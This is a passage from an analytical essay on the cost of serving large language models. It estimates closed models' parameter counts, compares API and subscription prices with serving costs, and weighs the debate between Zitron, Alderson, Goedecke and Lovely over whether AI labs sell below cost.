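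The hosts' reported margins suggest that the cost of running GLM-5 is near the middle of the range. A host that charges the common price and earns a gross margin of 45% to 60% spends 50 to 68 cents per million tokens, about twice what a large owner would.

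## Which open-weight model can stand in for a closed one?

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the size of their models, so anyone using the benchmark has to choose an open-weight model as a stand-in. That choice can change the cost estimate more than rent, electricity or utilisation. The number of active parameters matters most. Qwen 3.5 has 17 billion, Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion, and Kimi K3 has 104 billion according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (low) vs. GPT-5.6 Luna (max)*. Guesses for the largest closed models go up to a trillion or more.

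### How outsiders guess a model's size

Output speed is a weak guide to a closed model's size. A larger model has more weights to read at each step, but speed also depends on how a company serves the model. Two hosts run V4.1 Flash at 48 and 227 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at 62 tokens per second, which is within the range for V4.1 Flash, a model with 8 billion active input parameters. A model with 10 trillion parameters could also reach that speed. At 8 bits, its weights would fill half the memory of a GB300 rack, and the rack's 72 GPUs could read them all in about 23 milliseconds. That allows 43 steps per second, and multi-token prediction can yield two or more tokens per step.

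Price is a worse clue to a model's size. In July 2026 Elon Musk called his company's Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). It cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Judging size by price would make Grok 2.5 times smaller based on the input rate, or about 4 times smaller based on the output rate. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged a third of the previous Opus price. In *AI Value Capture*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) think the margin rose anyway, because better software and newer chips had cut the cost by even more. Using price this way is also circular, because assuming that a low price means a model is cheap to run rules out the possibility that it is sold at a loss.

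The memory of available hardware sets a loose upper limit on the size of a closed model. Eight H100s have 640 GB, while a GB300 rack has about 20 TB, so labs can now serve much larger models than they could in 2024. But a lab doesn't have to fill a rack, and it can spread a model over several. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, so outsiders can't be sure which limit applies.

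Rumours and Musk's public remarks put the largest current models at 5 to 10 trillion total parameters, but nobody outside the labs can check these figures. A model with 5 trillion parameters would have about 150 billion active if it used one in 33 for each token, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does, while one with 10 trillion would have 1.25 trillion active if it used one in eight.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, a method that doesn't depend on how a lab serves its models. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum, so it has to store the fact, and storage takes parameters. Li put about 1,300 usable questions of this kind to 93 open-weight models and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Applying that relationship to closed models' scores gives estimates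 of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 1.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. The 90% ranges extend about a factor of three either way, which for Opus 4.6 means 0.5 to 5.1 trillion.

Li left GLM-5.2 out when fitting the curve, so it can be used to check the method. The method estimates that GLM-5.2 has about 1.0 trillion parameters, a third more than its actual 753 billion, which is a good result for a method this coarse.

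The estimates for closed models are much less stable. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although Li wrote that it didn't, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After correcting both problems, they estimated 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Opus 4.7. Their scoring fits the open-weight models less well, so it isn't clearly better, and they treat the gap between the two sets of estimates as a sign that the method is fragile. Refusals also cause errors. Li's curve puts Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, about a seventh of the estimate for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to the newer model refusing more questions. The scores track total parameters much better than active ones.

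### From 17 billion active parameters to a trillion

In *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic 5k per Claude Code user*, Alderson compares Opus 4.6 with Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which sold for about a tenth of the price. He thinks Kimi K2.5 is "probably approaching the upper limit of what you can efficiently serve". But many companies now host Kimi K3, which has three times as many active parameters.

The case for a far larger model starts from training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Suppose a lab can spend 10²⁷ operations, roughly three months on a 300-megawatt cluster, and gets the best results from 120 tokens of text per active parameter. Then

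active parameters = √(10²⁷ ÷ (6 × 120)) ≈ 1.2 trillion

This formula gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of serving it, so a lab with many customers has good reason to train a smaller model on more text. The calculation also applies to a lab's largest model, and Opus was no longer Anthropic's largest by spring 2026, when the company announced Mythos at five times Opus's price. With a quarter of the training operations, the formula gives about 600 billion parameters.

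The next table shows how much the choice of model matters, starting from Wickham's 25 cents per million tokens for Kimi K3. The third column assumes that cost rises in proportion to active parameters, as the amount of arithmetic does. With long contexts, though, much of the cost of output comes from reading the KV cache, which tends to grow more slowly than the model. Llama 3.1 405B has more than five times as many parameters as Qwen-2.5 72B, but its KV cache is only 1.6 times as large per token. The last column therefore assumes that cost rises with the square root of active parameters.

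| Stand-in | Active parameters | Reference price, in proportion | Reference price, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 17 billion | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Hypothetical closed model | 1 trillion | $2.40 | $0.78 |

Replacing Qwen 3.5 with the hypothetical trillion-parameter model multiplies the reference price by 59 under one assumption and by 8 under the other. The list price of Opus 4.6 averages $1.88 with Wickham's mix of tokens, so serving the hypothetical model could cost more than that or less than half as much. The scaling is crude because it ignores differences in attention design, which greatly affect cache size.

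Li's estimate for Opus 4.6 best matches the models in the middle of the table. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion total parameters, is just below the 90% range, while Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 are inside it. A model with a trillion active parameters, one-eighth of its total, would have 8 trillion, well above the range. Since refusals make Li's figures more likely to be too low than too high, Kimi K3 is the safer stand-in for Opus. Using a model that is too small will overstate the lab's margin.

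### What agents pay for Opus, and why the mix matters

Choosing the right model isn't enough if the price and the cost refer to different kinds of use. In May 2026 Nishball and colleagues estimated that agentic use of Claude Opus 4.7 costs about $0.99 per million tokens on average, although its list prices were $5 for input and $25 for output. In SemiAnalysis' own use of Claude Code, there were about 300 input tokens for every output token, and more than 90% of the input came from cache, at 50 cents per million. If *h* is the share of input that comes from cache,

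average price = (300 × (0.50 × *h* + 5 × (1 − *h*)) + 25) ÷ 301

A cache-hit rate of 90.9% gives $0.99. Cached input and new input then each make up 46% of the bill, and output, despite its $25 rate, only 8%. At a 95% hit rate the average price falls to 81 cents, and at 80% it rises to $1.48. (The formula leaves out any surcharge for storing input in the cache.)

Other agents produce more output for the same amount of input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the token mix on programming tasks with Kimi K3 at different levels of reasoning effort. The table applies several mixes to the Opus 4.7 price list.

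| Mix | New input | Cached input | Output | Average price, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis' own use | 9.1% | 90.6% | 0.3% | $0.99 |
| Kimi K3 tasks, maximum effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% | $1.25 |
| Kimi K3 tasks, low effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% | $1.68 |
| Wickham's mix | 4.8% | 90.5% | 4.8% | $1.88 |

All of these are prices that a customer pays. None of them, including the $0.99, says what Anthropic spends on a token.

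The lab's cost also falls when more of the tokens come from cache, probably faster than the price. Wickham's 25 cents per million tokens comes to $5.25 for a million output tokens and 20 million input tokens. In SemiAnalysis' mix, a million output tokens come with 300 million input tokens, about 27 million of them new. By the prefill formula, a GB300 that costs $4 an hour and runs at 70% of its peak can process a million new Kimi K3 tokens for about 7 cents, so the extra new input adds about $1.70. The total is then about $6.95 for 301 million tokens, or 2.3 cents per million.

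That figure is too low because it leaves out the cost of storing and reading longer conversations. But it is the same order of magnitude as the 0.9 cents that SemiAnalysis measured when it replayed coding sessions on V4 Pro, which has about half as many active parameters. So moving from Wickham's mix to SemiAnalysis' roughly halves the price but might cut the cost by up to 90%. Comparing the $0.99 with Wickham's 25 cents would make the lab's margin look much too small.

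### Context length and speed

Anthropic has charged the same rates for Opus 4.8 at any length up to a million tokens of context, but long conversations cost more to serve. If a model stores 70 KB of cache per token, as DeepSeek V3 does, and reads the whole cache for each output token, that reading alone costs about 10 cents per million output tokens with a context of 8,000 tokens, $1.30 with 100,000 and $13 with a million, on a GB300 at $4 an hour. Multi-token prediction would lower all three figures, and newer designs such as V4 read only part of the cache. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which design Opus uses. Whatever the design, a cost measured with 8,000-token prompts is a poor reference for coding agents, whose requests often exceed 100,000 tokens.

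The stand-in must also run at the same speed as the closed model, because speed affects cost. V4 Pro on a GB300, for example, costs ten times as much per token at 157 tokens per second as at 64. Anthropic charges six times the normal price for the fast version of Opus, so the fast and normal versions each need their own reference price.

### Tokens per task

Customers pay by the token, but models differ greatly in how many tokens they need to finish the same job. The main reason is reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working through a problem and which providers bill as output. Reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across the reasoning models in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026).

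As a result, a model with a lower price per token can cost more to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models in pairs on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price had the higher total cost. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more over all the tasks. On one competition maths problem that both solved, GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash produced 12,335. When Chen and colleagues left out the cost of reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a later version of the study found reversals in about a third of 336 comparisons. It also found that the number of turns and the growing context contributed to the reversals on agentic tasks.

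Artificial Analysis calculates each model's cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, by the number of tasks. The table shows figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) and a second Artificial Analysis page for July alongside list prices per million tokens. GLM-5.2's prices come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

| Model | Open weights | Input | Output | Cost per task |
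|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | $0.44 | $0.87 | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.5 | No | $2.00 | $6.00 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | $1.40 | $4.40 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | $5.00 | $25.00 | $1.80 |

Grok 4.5, a closed model, costs 43% more per input token and 36% more per output token than the open-weight GLM-5.2, but a cent less per task. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 rank in the same order on both measures, though the gap between them widens from 40% per token to 48% per task.

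Even a single model's token use varies with the task. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 used about a fifth fewer output tokens than its predecessor, K2.6. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis found that K3 used 120,000 output tokens per task, almost three times K2.6's 42,000, and took 56 minutes, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5.

The cost gap between open and closed models can also remain large when measured per task instead of per token. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), an agent that answered questions about data cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times as much as the 5.5 cents it cost with GLM. The GLM figure is an upper bound because the records didn't include how much of its input came from cache.

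A lab makes money on a token if the token's price exceeds its cost, however many tokens the task takes, and a longer answer then earns the lab more. Tokens per task matter when someone chooses the stand-in by quality, as Wickham does with Kimi K3 and Opus 5.5, because two models that do the same work can have very different costs per token if one is larger and needs fewer tokens. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* makes this argument about Mythos, which cost five times as much per token as Opus but solved the same problems with fewer tokens. A high price per token may therefore reflect a high cost per token, a high margin or both.

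An open-weight model's quality doesn't determine its cost. Willison describes an Artificial Analysis chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about 2.8 cents per task, while GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 at low effort cost about ten times as much for similar or lower scores. These are prices, so part of the difference could be profit margin. But if a stand-in is chosen by quality alone, the resulting cost estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

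Models also differ in their tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, sent the same prompts to several models. The prompts came to 0.99 times as many input tokens on Kimi K2.5 as on the GPT models, and about twice as many on the small Qwen-3.5-9B. Some of the difference may come from how each provider writes out the tool descriptions. Qwen had a lower list price than GPT-5 nano but cost 29% more per query.

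Anthropic changed its tokeniser with Opus 4.7 and kept the price per token. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in Hexaware's *The Rate Card Stopped Predicting the Bill* (2026), the new tokeniser may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text, so a customer who sends the same documents could pay up to 35% more for input. The GPU does about the same work for a token however much text it covers, so this doesn't affect a comparison of cost per token with price per token. It does affect comparisons based on the same text, where Opus 4.7 can be more expensive than 4.6 despite having the same blended price per token.

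### Will there be new models to compare with?

The benchmark also depends on developers continuing to release weights. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* describes signs of tightening, including Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark after releasing its Llama models. Alibaba has offered some models through its API before releasing their weights, and others only through the API. The licence of Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

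Kimi K3 was also available on Moonshot AI's API before anyone could download it. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach (2026) noted on 19 July that the company had promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot then released them, so the delay did little harm to outsiders.

Other developers still release open-weight models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, and Alderson notes that DeepSeek has loosened its terms. The American company Thinking Machines released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling in July, and Artificial Analysis lists a smaller successor in November. A group of large technology companies has publicly argued for open-weight models, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

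A licence like Kimi K2.6's doesn't stop anyone from measuring what a model costs to run. A licence that banned commercial hosting would remove the market prices but still allow private tests. Withholding the weights would do the most damage, because researchers would no longer see how the newest models are built, though they could still run the models they already have on newer chips and with better software.

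## Are closed labs selling tokens below the cost of serving them?

Closed labs probably don't sell tokens through the API below the cost of serving them, unless their models use several hundred billion parameters or more for each token. Whether a flat-rate subscription covers its cost depends on how much the customer uses it, and the heaviest users almost certainly cost more to serve than they pay.

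### API prices against the reference price

The table gives standard rates in dollars per million tokens from Anthropic's price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. The blended price uses Wickham's mix for coding agents and leaves out surcharges for storing input in the cache.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 2.65 |
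| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 2.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 15.00 | 0.99 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Several of these prices are identical across companies. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, pointed out that OpenAI's new flagship had the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2, and that both companies had cut their previous price by a fifth. The models are unlikely to cost exactly the same to run, so the labs are probably watching each other's prices, as hosts of open-weight models do.

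OpenAI also halved the price of its mid-range Sol model in September and attributed the cut to better inference and caching (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). That explanation fits the large software gains that SemiAnalysis measured on open-weight models over the same months, although a growing subsidy would also lower prices.

The next table shows the serving margin on each model if it had as many active parameters as Kimi K2.5 (32 billion), Kimi K3 (104 billion) or the hypothetical closed model of the previous section (a trillion). The calculation uses Wickham's figure of 25 cents per million tokens for Kimi K3 and assumes that cost rises in proportion to active parameters. The last column gives the number of active parameters above which the lab would lose money serving the model at list prices.

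| Model | Margin at 32 billion | Margin at 104 billion | Margin at 1 trillion | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 91% | 9% | 1.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97% | 90% | 3% | 1.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon | 94% | 81% | −82% | 550 billion |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 92% | 75% | −142% | 410 billion |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 62% | −263% | 275 billion |

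If a real service got only half the throughput Wickham assumes, every break-even size would halve, and Opus 5.5 would lose money above 275 billion active parameters. If cost rises with the square root of size rather than in proportion to it, Opus 5.5 would break even at 2.9 trillion.

Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that Opus uses 550 billion parameters for each token. If that were one-eighth of its parameters, it would have 4.4 trillion in total, near the top of Li's range for Opus 4.6. At Kimi K3's ratio of one in 27, it would have about 15 trillion, far above that range. Opus would therefore have to be both very large and unusually dense to lose money at list prices.

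Labs earn better margins when customers use the cache more heavily, as they do in real coding sessions. In SemiAnalysis' mix of 300 input tokens per output token, Opus 5.5 costs a customer 61 cents per million tokens. SemiAnalysis replayed coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 49 billion active parameters, and measured a serving cost of 0.9 cents per million tokens. Scaling that to a trillion active parameters and 60% utilisation gives 31 cents, so even the largest model in the table would earn a margin of about 50%.

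Long contexts do little to change this. Reading a million-token cache like DeepSeek V3's costs about $13 per million output tokens, or 0.6 cents for a typical agent's answer of 444 tokens. The customer pays 20 cents for the cached input alone on every request.

Closed labs are more likely to lose money on some of their special offers. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast, down from six times the normal price. In one of SemiAnalysis' tests on a GB300, raising V4 Pro's speed from 64 to 157 tokens per second increased its cost tenfold. A tenfold increase from 25 cents would bring the cost to $2.50, nearly all of the $2.65 that Anthropic charges for fast Opus 5.5 with Wickham's mix. But in the test with coding sessions, doubling the speed from 75 to 150 tokens per second on a GB200 only tripled the cost, which would leave a comfortable margin.

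OpenAI sells an even faster "ultrafast" mode for its 6.2 models at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027, and six times after that. Until the end of November, Google returned half of customers' spending on Gemini 4 Carbon as credits. At the price after credits, Google would have lost money on the model if it had more than 275 billion active parameters.

Discounts on requests that can wait are weaker signs of selling below cost. All three companies halve the price of these requests, and at half price Opus 5.5 still brings in 2.6 times the cost of serving Kimi K3.

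The cheapest models seem the most likely to be subsidized, because Haiku 5.5 would lose money if it had more than 16 billion active parameters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has the same prices as Haiku, 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output. But CoreWeave sells DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 8 billion active input parameters, at almost the same blended price, so a small enough model could cover its serving cost. Anthropic also charges five times as much for Haiku when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which suggests that it tracks the cost of serving the model closely.

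### The $200 plan and the $5,000 of computing

A subscriber pays a fixed fee to use the model up to a limit, so the price per token depends on how many tokens the subscriber uses. The best-known dispute about subscription prices began in March 2026 with a Forbes article about Cursor, a start-up that buys Anthropic's models and makes a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Forbes gave two figures from different sources. According to The Decoder, an internal analysis at Cursor found that a subscriber to Anthropic's $200-a-month plan could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025. A separate person, who had seen analyses of "the company's" spending on computing, said a subscriber to the same plan could now use about $5,000. Many readers concluded that Anthropic was losing $4,800 a month on customers who used that much.

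Alderson replied that Forbes' sources had probably confused Anthropic's retail prices with its costs. Opus 4.6 sold for $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and a heavy user could plausibly use $5,000 worth of tokens a month at those rates. That $5,000 would be a real cost to Cursor, which paid Anthropic's prices or something close to them, but Anthropic pays only for the computing.

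Alderson's reading is plausible, but it is an inference. He attributes the $5,000 to Cursor's internal analysis, whereas The Decoder attributes only the $2,000 to it. If the $5,000 came from a different source who had seen Anthropic's own computing bills, it could be a cost. In that case, either the user consumed far more than $5,000 at retail prices, or the model cost about as much to serve as Anthropic charged for it.

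To check that $5,000 was a realistic retail figure, Alderson took a user who reported 150 to 200 million tokens a day. He assumed that 90% of the tokens were input and that 95% of the input came from cache. He arrived at $400 to $600 a day, which he converted to $4,200 to $6,000 a month. That monthly figure would cover only about ten days of use, and his assumptions give $14,000 to $19,000 over 30 days.

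His conclusion still holds with a more realistic mix of tokens. One output token in ten is far too many for a coding agent, and the output tokens make his daily figure so high. SemiAnalysis' average price of 99 cents per million tokens, measured on Opus 4.7 at the same list prices, gives $150 to $200 a day, or $4,500 to $5,900 over 30 days.

### Is the true cost a tenth of the list price?

Alderson estimated Anthropic's costs from the prices of two open-weight models on OpenRouter. Per million tokens, Qwen 3.5 cost 39 cents for input and $2.34 for output, and Kimi K2.5 cost 45 cents and $2.25. Both were roughly a tenth of Opus 4.6's price, so he estimated that $5,000 worth of tokens cost Anthropic about $500 to serve. He put its loss on the most extreme customers at $300 a month.

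He says the ratio holds for cached tokens too, but the host he cites charged 7 cents for cached input on Kimi K2.5, about a seventh of Anthropic's 50 cents. Kimi's blended price is still 10% of Opus 4.6's with Wickham's token mix and 11% with SemiAnalysis's.

Qwen 3.5 fits less well. In November a host with exactly the prices Alderson quotes gave no discount for cached input. Its blended price is 26% of Opus 4.6's with Wickham's mix and 40% with SemiAnalysis'. The host's costs may be a smaller share, since a cached token costs it much less than a new one. Still, the prices Alderson chose can give a wide range of ratios once caching is included.

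With Kimi K3 as the stand-in, Wickham's 25 cents is 13% of Opus 4.6's blended price and 19% of Opus 5.5's, so the table repeats Alderson's calculation at 20% and 30%. The first two rows use figures Alderson takes from Anthropic's data on Claude Code, which put average use at about $6 a day at API prices and 90% of developers below $12. The last two use a test in which SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks on $200 plans until it reached their limits. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, reported the test, and DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes it.

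| Monthly use at API prices | Cost at 10% | Cost at 20% | Cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 (average developer) | $18 | $36 | $54 |
| $360 (nine in ten developers use less) | $36 | $72 | $108 |
| $2,500 (half of Forbes' figure) | $250 | $500 | $750 |
| $5,000 (Forbes) | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $8,000 (Anthropic's limit, SemiAnalysis) | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| $14,000 (OpenAI's limit, SemiAnalysis) | $1,400 | $2,800 | $4,200 |

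A $200-a-month subscriber becomes unprofitable once their monthly use, valued at list prices, exceeds $2,000 if serving costs 10% of the list price, $1,000 if it costs 20%, and $667 if it costs 30%. Alderson says he uses about half of his weekly allowance. By his own figures, Anthropic loses about $50 a month on him, though he reckons it breaks even or makes money.

The average developer is profitable for Anthropic on the $100 and $200 plans in every column. On the $20 plan, Anthropic makes $2 in the 10% column and loses $16 in the 20% column. Alderson's claim that the average subscriber is "very likely" profitable therefore depends on the plan. It also depends on whether the $6 average applies to subscribers, because developers who pay by the token have a reason to use fewer tokens.

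Whether the $200 plan makes money overall depends on how many subscribers use it heavily. Suppose heavy users each use $5,000 worth of tokens a month and the rest use $180 worth. The plan then breaks even when heavy users make up 38% of subscribers if serving the tokens costs 10% of their price, 17% if it costs 20%, and 10% if it costs 30%. If heavy users instead use $8,000 worth, the figure SemiAnalysis found, these break-even shares fall to 23%, 10% and 6%.

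When Anthropic introduced weekly limits, it said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. If that held for the $200 plan, the plan would make money in all six cases. But the 5% figure covers every plan, and the share is probably higher on the $200 plan because people who expect to use Claude heavily choose it. Other subscribers on that plan may come close to the limit without reaching it.

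The retail value of a plan also changes when list prices do. With Wickham's mix, tokens that cost $5,000 on Opus 4.6 cost about $3,500 on Opus 5.5, so the apparent subsidy has shrunk by $1,500 even if Anthropic spends as much on computing as before. The retail figure measures revenue that Anthropic actually loses only when GPUs are scarce and a subscriber's tokens displace ones it could have sold through the API. That loss is a reason to restrict subscribers even if their fees cover the cost of serving them.

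In May 2026, Anthropic announced that from June 15, subscribers who ran Claude through other companies' tools or automated scripts would no longer draw on their normal allowance for that use. Zed, which makes a code editor, said the use would instead draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, and that customers could pay API rates once the credit ran out. The credit equals the price of the plan, so a customer who used the plan only in these ways would get no discount from API prices.

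Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) attributes such changes to automation, because software isn't limited to the dozens or hundreds of prompts a person sends in a day. Anthropic has also ended flat fees for large companies. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes a move from seats at $40 or $200 a month to seats at $10 or $20, with all use billed separately by the token. The old fees worked only as long as most employees used a small part of what their companies had paid for.

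OpenAI, by contrast, offered new business customers two months of free use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex's engineering lead, whom Willison quotes, had promised in April to keep it in the free and $20 plans, and said OpenAI would not break users' trust "even if it means momentarily earning less". That comes close to admitting that OpenAI subsidizes those plans, though not API sales.

### Zitron's case and the replies to it

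Ed Zitron has argued for years that the labs lose money on what they sell. In *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he writes that companies building on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lose money even though the labs already sell to them at a loss. He adds that the promised relief from cheaper inference and new chips had not come.

Zitron's evidence on subscriptions comes from CCusage, a program that reads a Claude Code user's logs and prices the tokens at API rates. In *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, he calls it a "relatively-accurate barometer" of what a user costs Anthropic. He concedes that the true cost may be lower than the API price and that outsiders don't know what it is, but he doubts it is much lower because Anthropic was expected to lose $3 billion that year. In *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, he says Anthropic had until recently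 let customers use more than $8 of computing for each dollar they paid in subscriptions. He believes the labs want to get users hooked on loss-making products and then raise prices.

Zitron has also obtained figures from people with knowledge of Amazon's billing. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* reports that Anthropic's Amazon cloud bill exceeded its revenue, an estimated $2.55 billion, and that Cursor's bill rose from $6.2 million in May 2025 to $12.6 million in June. Zitron links Cursor's cash problems to pricing tiers that Anthropic introduced at the time, which he sees as the start of a "Subprime AI Crisis" of rising prices.

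The Amazon bill is the strongest evidence here because Anthropic actually owed the money. But a cloud bill can include training as well as serving, and the $3 billion loss includes both, so neither shows whether a token sells for less than it costs to produce. CCusage has the same weakness as the Forbes figure, since it reports retail prices as costs.

Half of Zitron's prediction has come true. The labs have tightened flat-rate plans, which in effect raises the price for heavy users, but API prices have fallen. This is more consistent with the labs subsidizing subscriptions and profiting from API sales than with their losing money on both.

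Goedecke answers the claim about API sales by estimating the cost of hardware and power. He assumes that a dense 70-billion-parameter model running on four A100s produces two million tokens an hour. The chips cost $80,000, or about 91 cents per million tokens over five years, and electricity and cooling add 13 cents. OpenAI charged $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4-mini, which Goedecke guesses is smaller than his example, so the margin would be at least 77%.

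His estimate uses a low throughput, about 140 tokens per second per GPU, which raises the cost per token, but it leaves out interest, staff, servers and the cost of processing input. Scaled up to Kimi K3's size, it gives $1.54 per million output tokens. Wickham's estimate implies $5.25 when the whole cost is assigned to output. With Wickham's token mix, Opus 5.5 brings in $27.80 per million output tokens, including revenue from input, so either cost would leave a large margin.

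Goedecke agrees with Zitron about subscriptions. He calls near-unlimited use for a monthly fee "almost certainly not profitable", and says using the API in Claude Code instead would cost ten times as much. Alderson disagrees, mainly because he counts the subscribers who use only a small part of their allowance.

Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, used OpenAI's financial figures to argue against Zitron, though he does not claim that OpenAI is profitable. He says in the comments that a company that makes money on its typical customer can grow until it covers even very large fixed costs, while one that loses money on that customer runs out of cash faster as it grows. He accuses Zitron of first claiming that OpenAI loses money on its typical customer, then retreating to the argument that training belongs in the cost of sales.

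Two of Lovely's supporting arguments are weaker. He says investors who can see OpenAI's books would not invest if it lost money on each sale, but investors have often financed companies that did so to win customers. He also asks why the models write such long answers if each token loses money. The question is fair for the API, where customers pay for every token, but subscribers pay the same fee however long the answers are.

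One of his readers objects that a 60% margin isn't enough when $200 buys $4,000 worth of tokens. That is correct for that customer, because at a 60% margin the tokens cost the lab 40% of the list price, or $1,600, to serve, and it loses $1,400. A lab can therefore have positive margins on its API and across the whole company while losing heavily on some subscribers.

### Costs outside the estimate

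Lovely's readers and other sceptics also point out costs that a per-token calculation can miss. Some would make the estimate wrong, and others concern whether the business as a whole can last.

Several readers suspect that the labs hide the cost of free users under marketing. Lovely responds by citing a report from The Information that OpenAI counts this computing in its cost of sales by default. Anthropic instead lists it separately among its operating expenses. Free use doesn't change the cost of serving a paid token, and revenue at list prices could cover a lot of it. If Opus 5.5 costs as much to serve as Kimi K3, Anthropic could give away 4.3 tokens for every one it sold at list price and still cover its computing costs. If Opus 5.5 costs twice as much to serve, it could give away 1.6.

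Unused capacity does weaken the estimate, because Wickham assumes 75% utilisation and a lab may sign contracts for computing long before it has the customers. If Opus 5.5 is the size of Kimi K3, utilisation would have to fall to 14% before it lost money. For Sonnet 5.5 the threshold is 28%, which imec's figures suggest would be ordinary for a company's internal tools but very poor for a large provider. Capacity that a lab holds for future growth or training is not part of the cost of serving today's requests.

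A lab's costs are harder to determine when an investor supplies it with computing below market rates, as Axios reported Microsoft did for OpenAI. If a lab paid $2.31 for a GPU-hour that would rent for $8.92, serving Kimi K3 would cost it 14 cents per million tokens but use computing worth 56 cents at market rates. The list price of Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Carbon covers both amounts. Serving a model with 300 billion active parameters would cost the lab about 42 cents per million tokens and use computing worth $1.61. If the lab charged the same list price for that model, it would record a profit while its supplier bore the loss.

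Investors may also be subsidising the labs' customers. Forbes reports that Cursor loses money on consumer subscriptions, although its business plans are profitable. One of Lovely's readers points out that a lab can profit from selling API tokens to a start-up that is spending investors' money, but only until that money runs out. This doesn't affect the cost per token, but it does mean that demand may not last at these prices.

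The most serious of these arguments, made by Zitron and several of Lovely's readers, is that models age so fast that training is a running cost of staying in business. One reader compares a model to "ripening fruit", worthless within months of a rival's release. The comparison has some basis, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and its successor on November 17th, but a new version may reuse much of the work on the old one.

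Answering one more request doesn't change a lab's training bill, so training can't turn a profitable request into a loss-making one. But a lab that stopped training would soon lose its customers, so its prices eventually have to pay for the next model. Goedecke accepts this and thinks it explains why the margins on inference are so high. Lovely accepts that research costs may stay high forever. He says the companies project that revenue will grow faster than those costs, though he doesn't consider this certain. One reader replies that Lovely hasn't shown why revenue should grow faster than a cost that never goes away.

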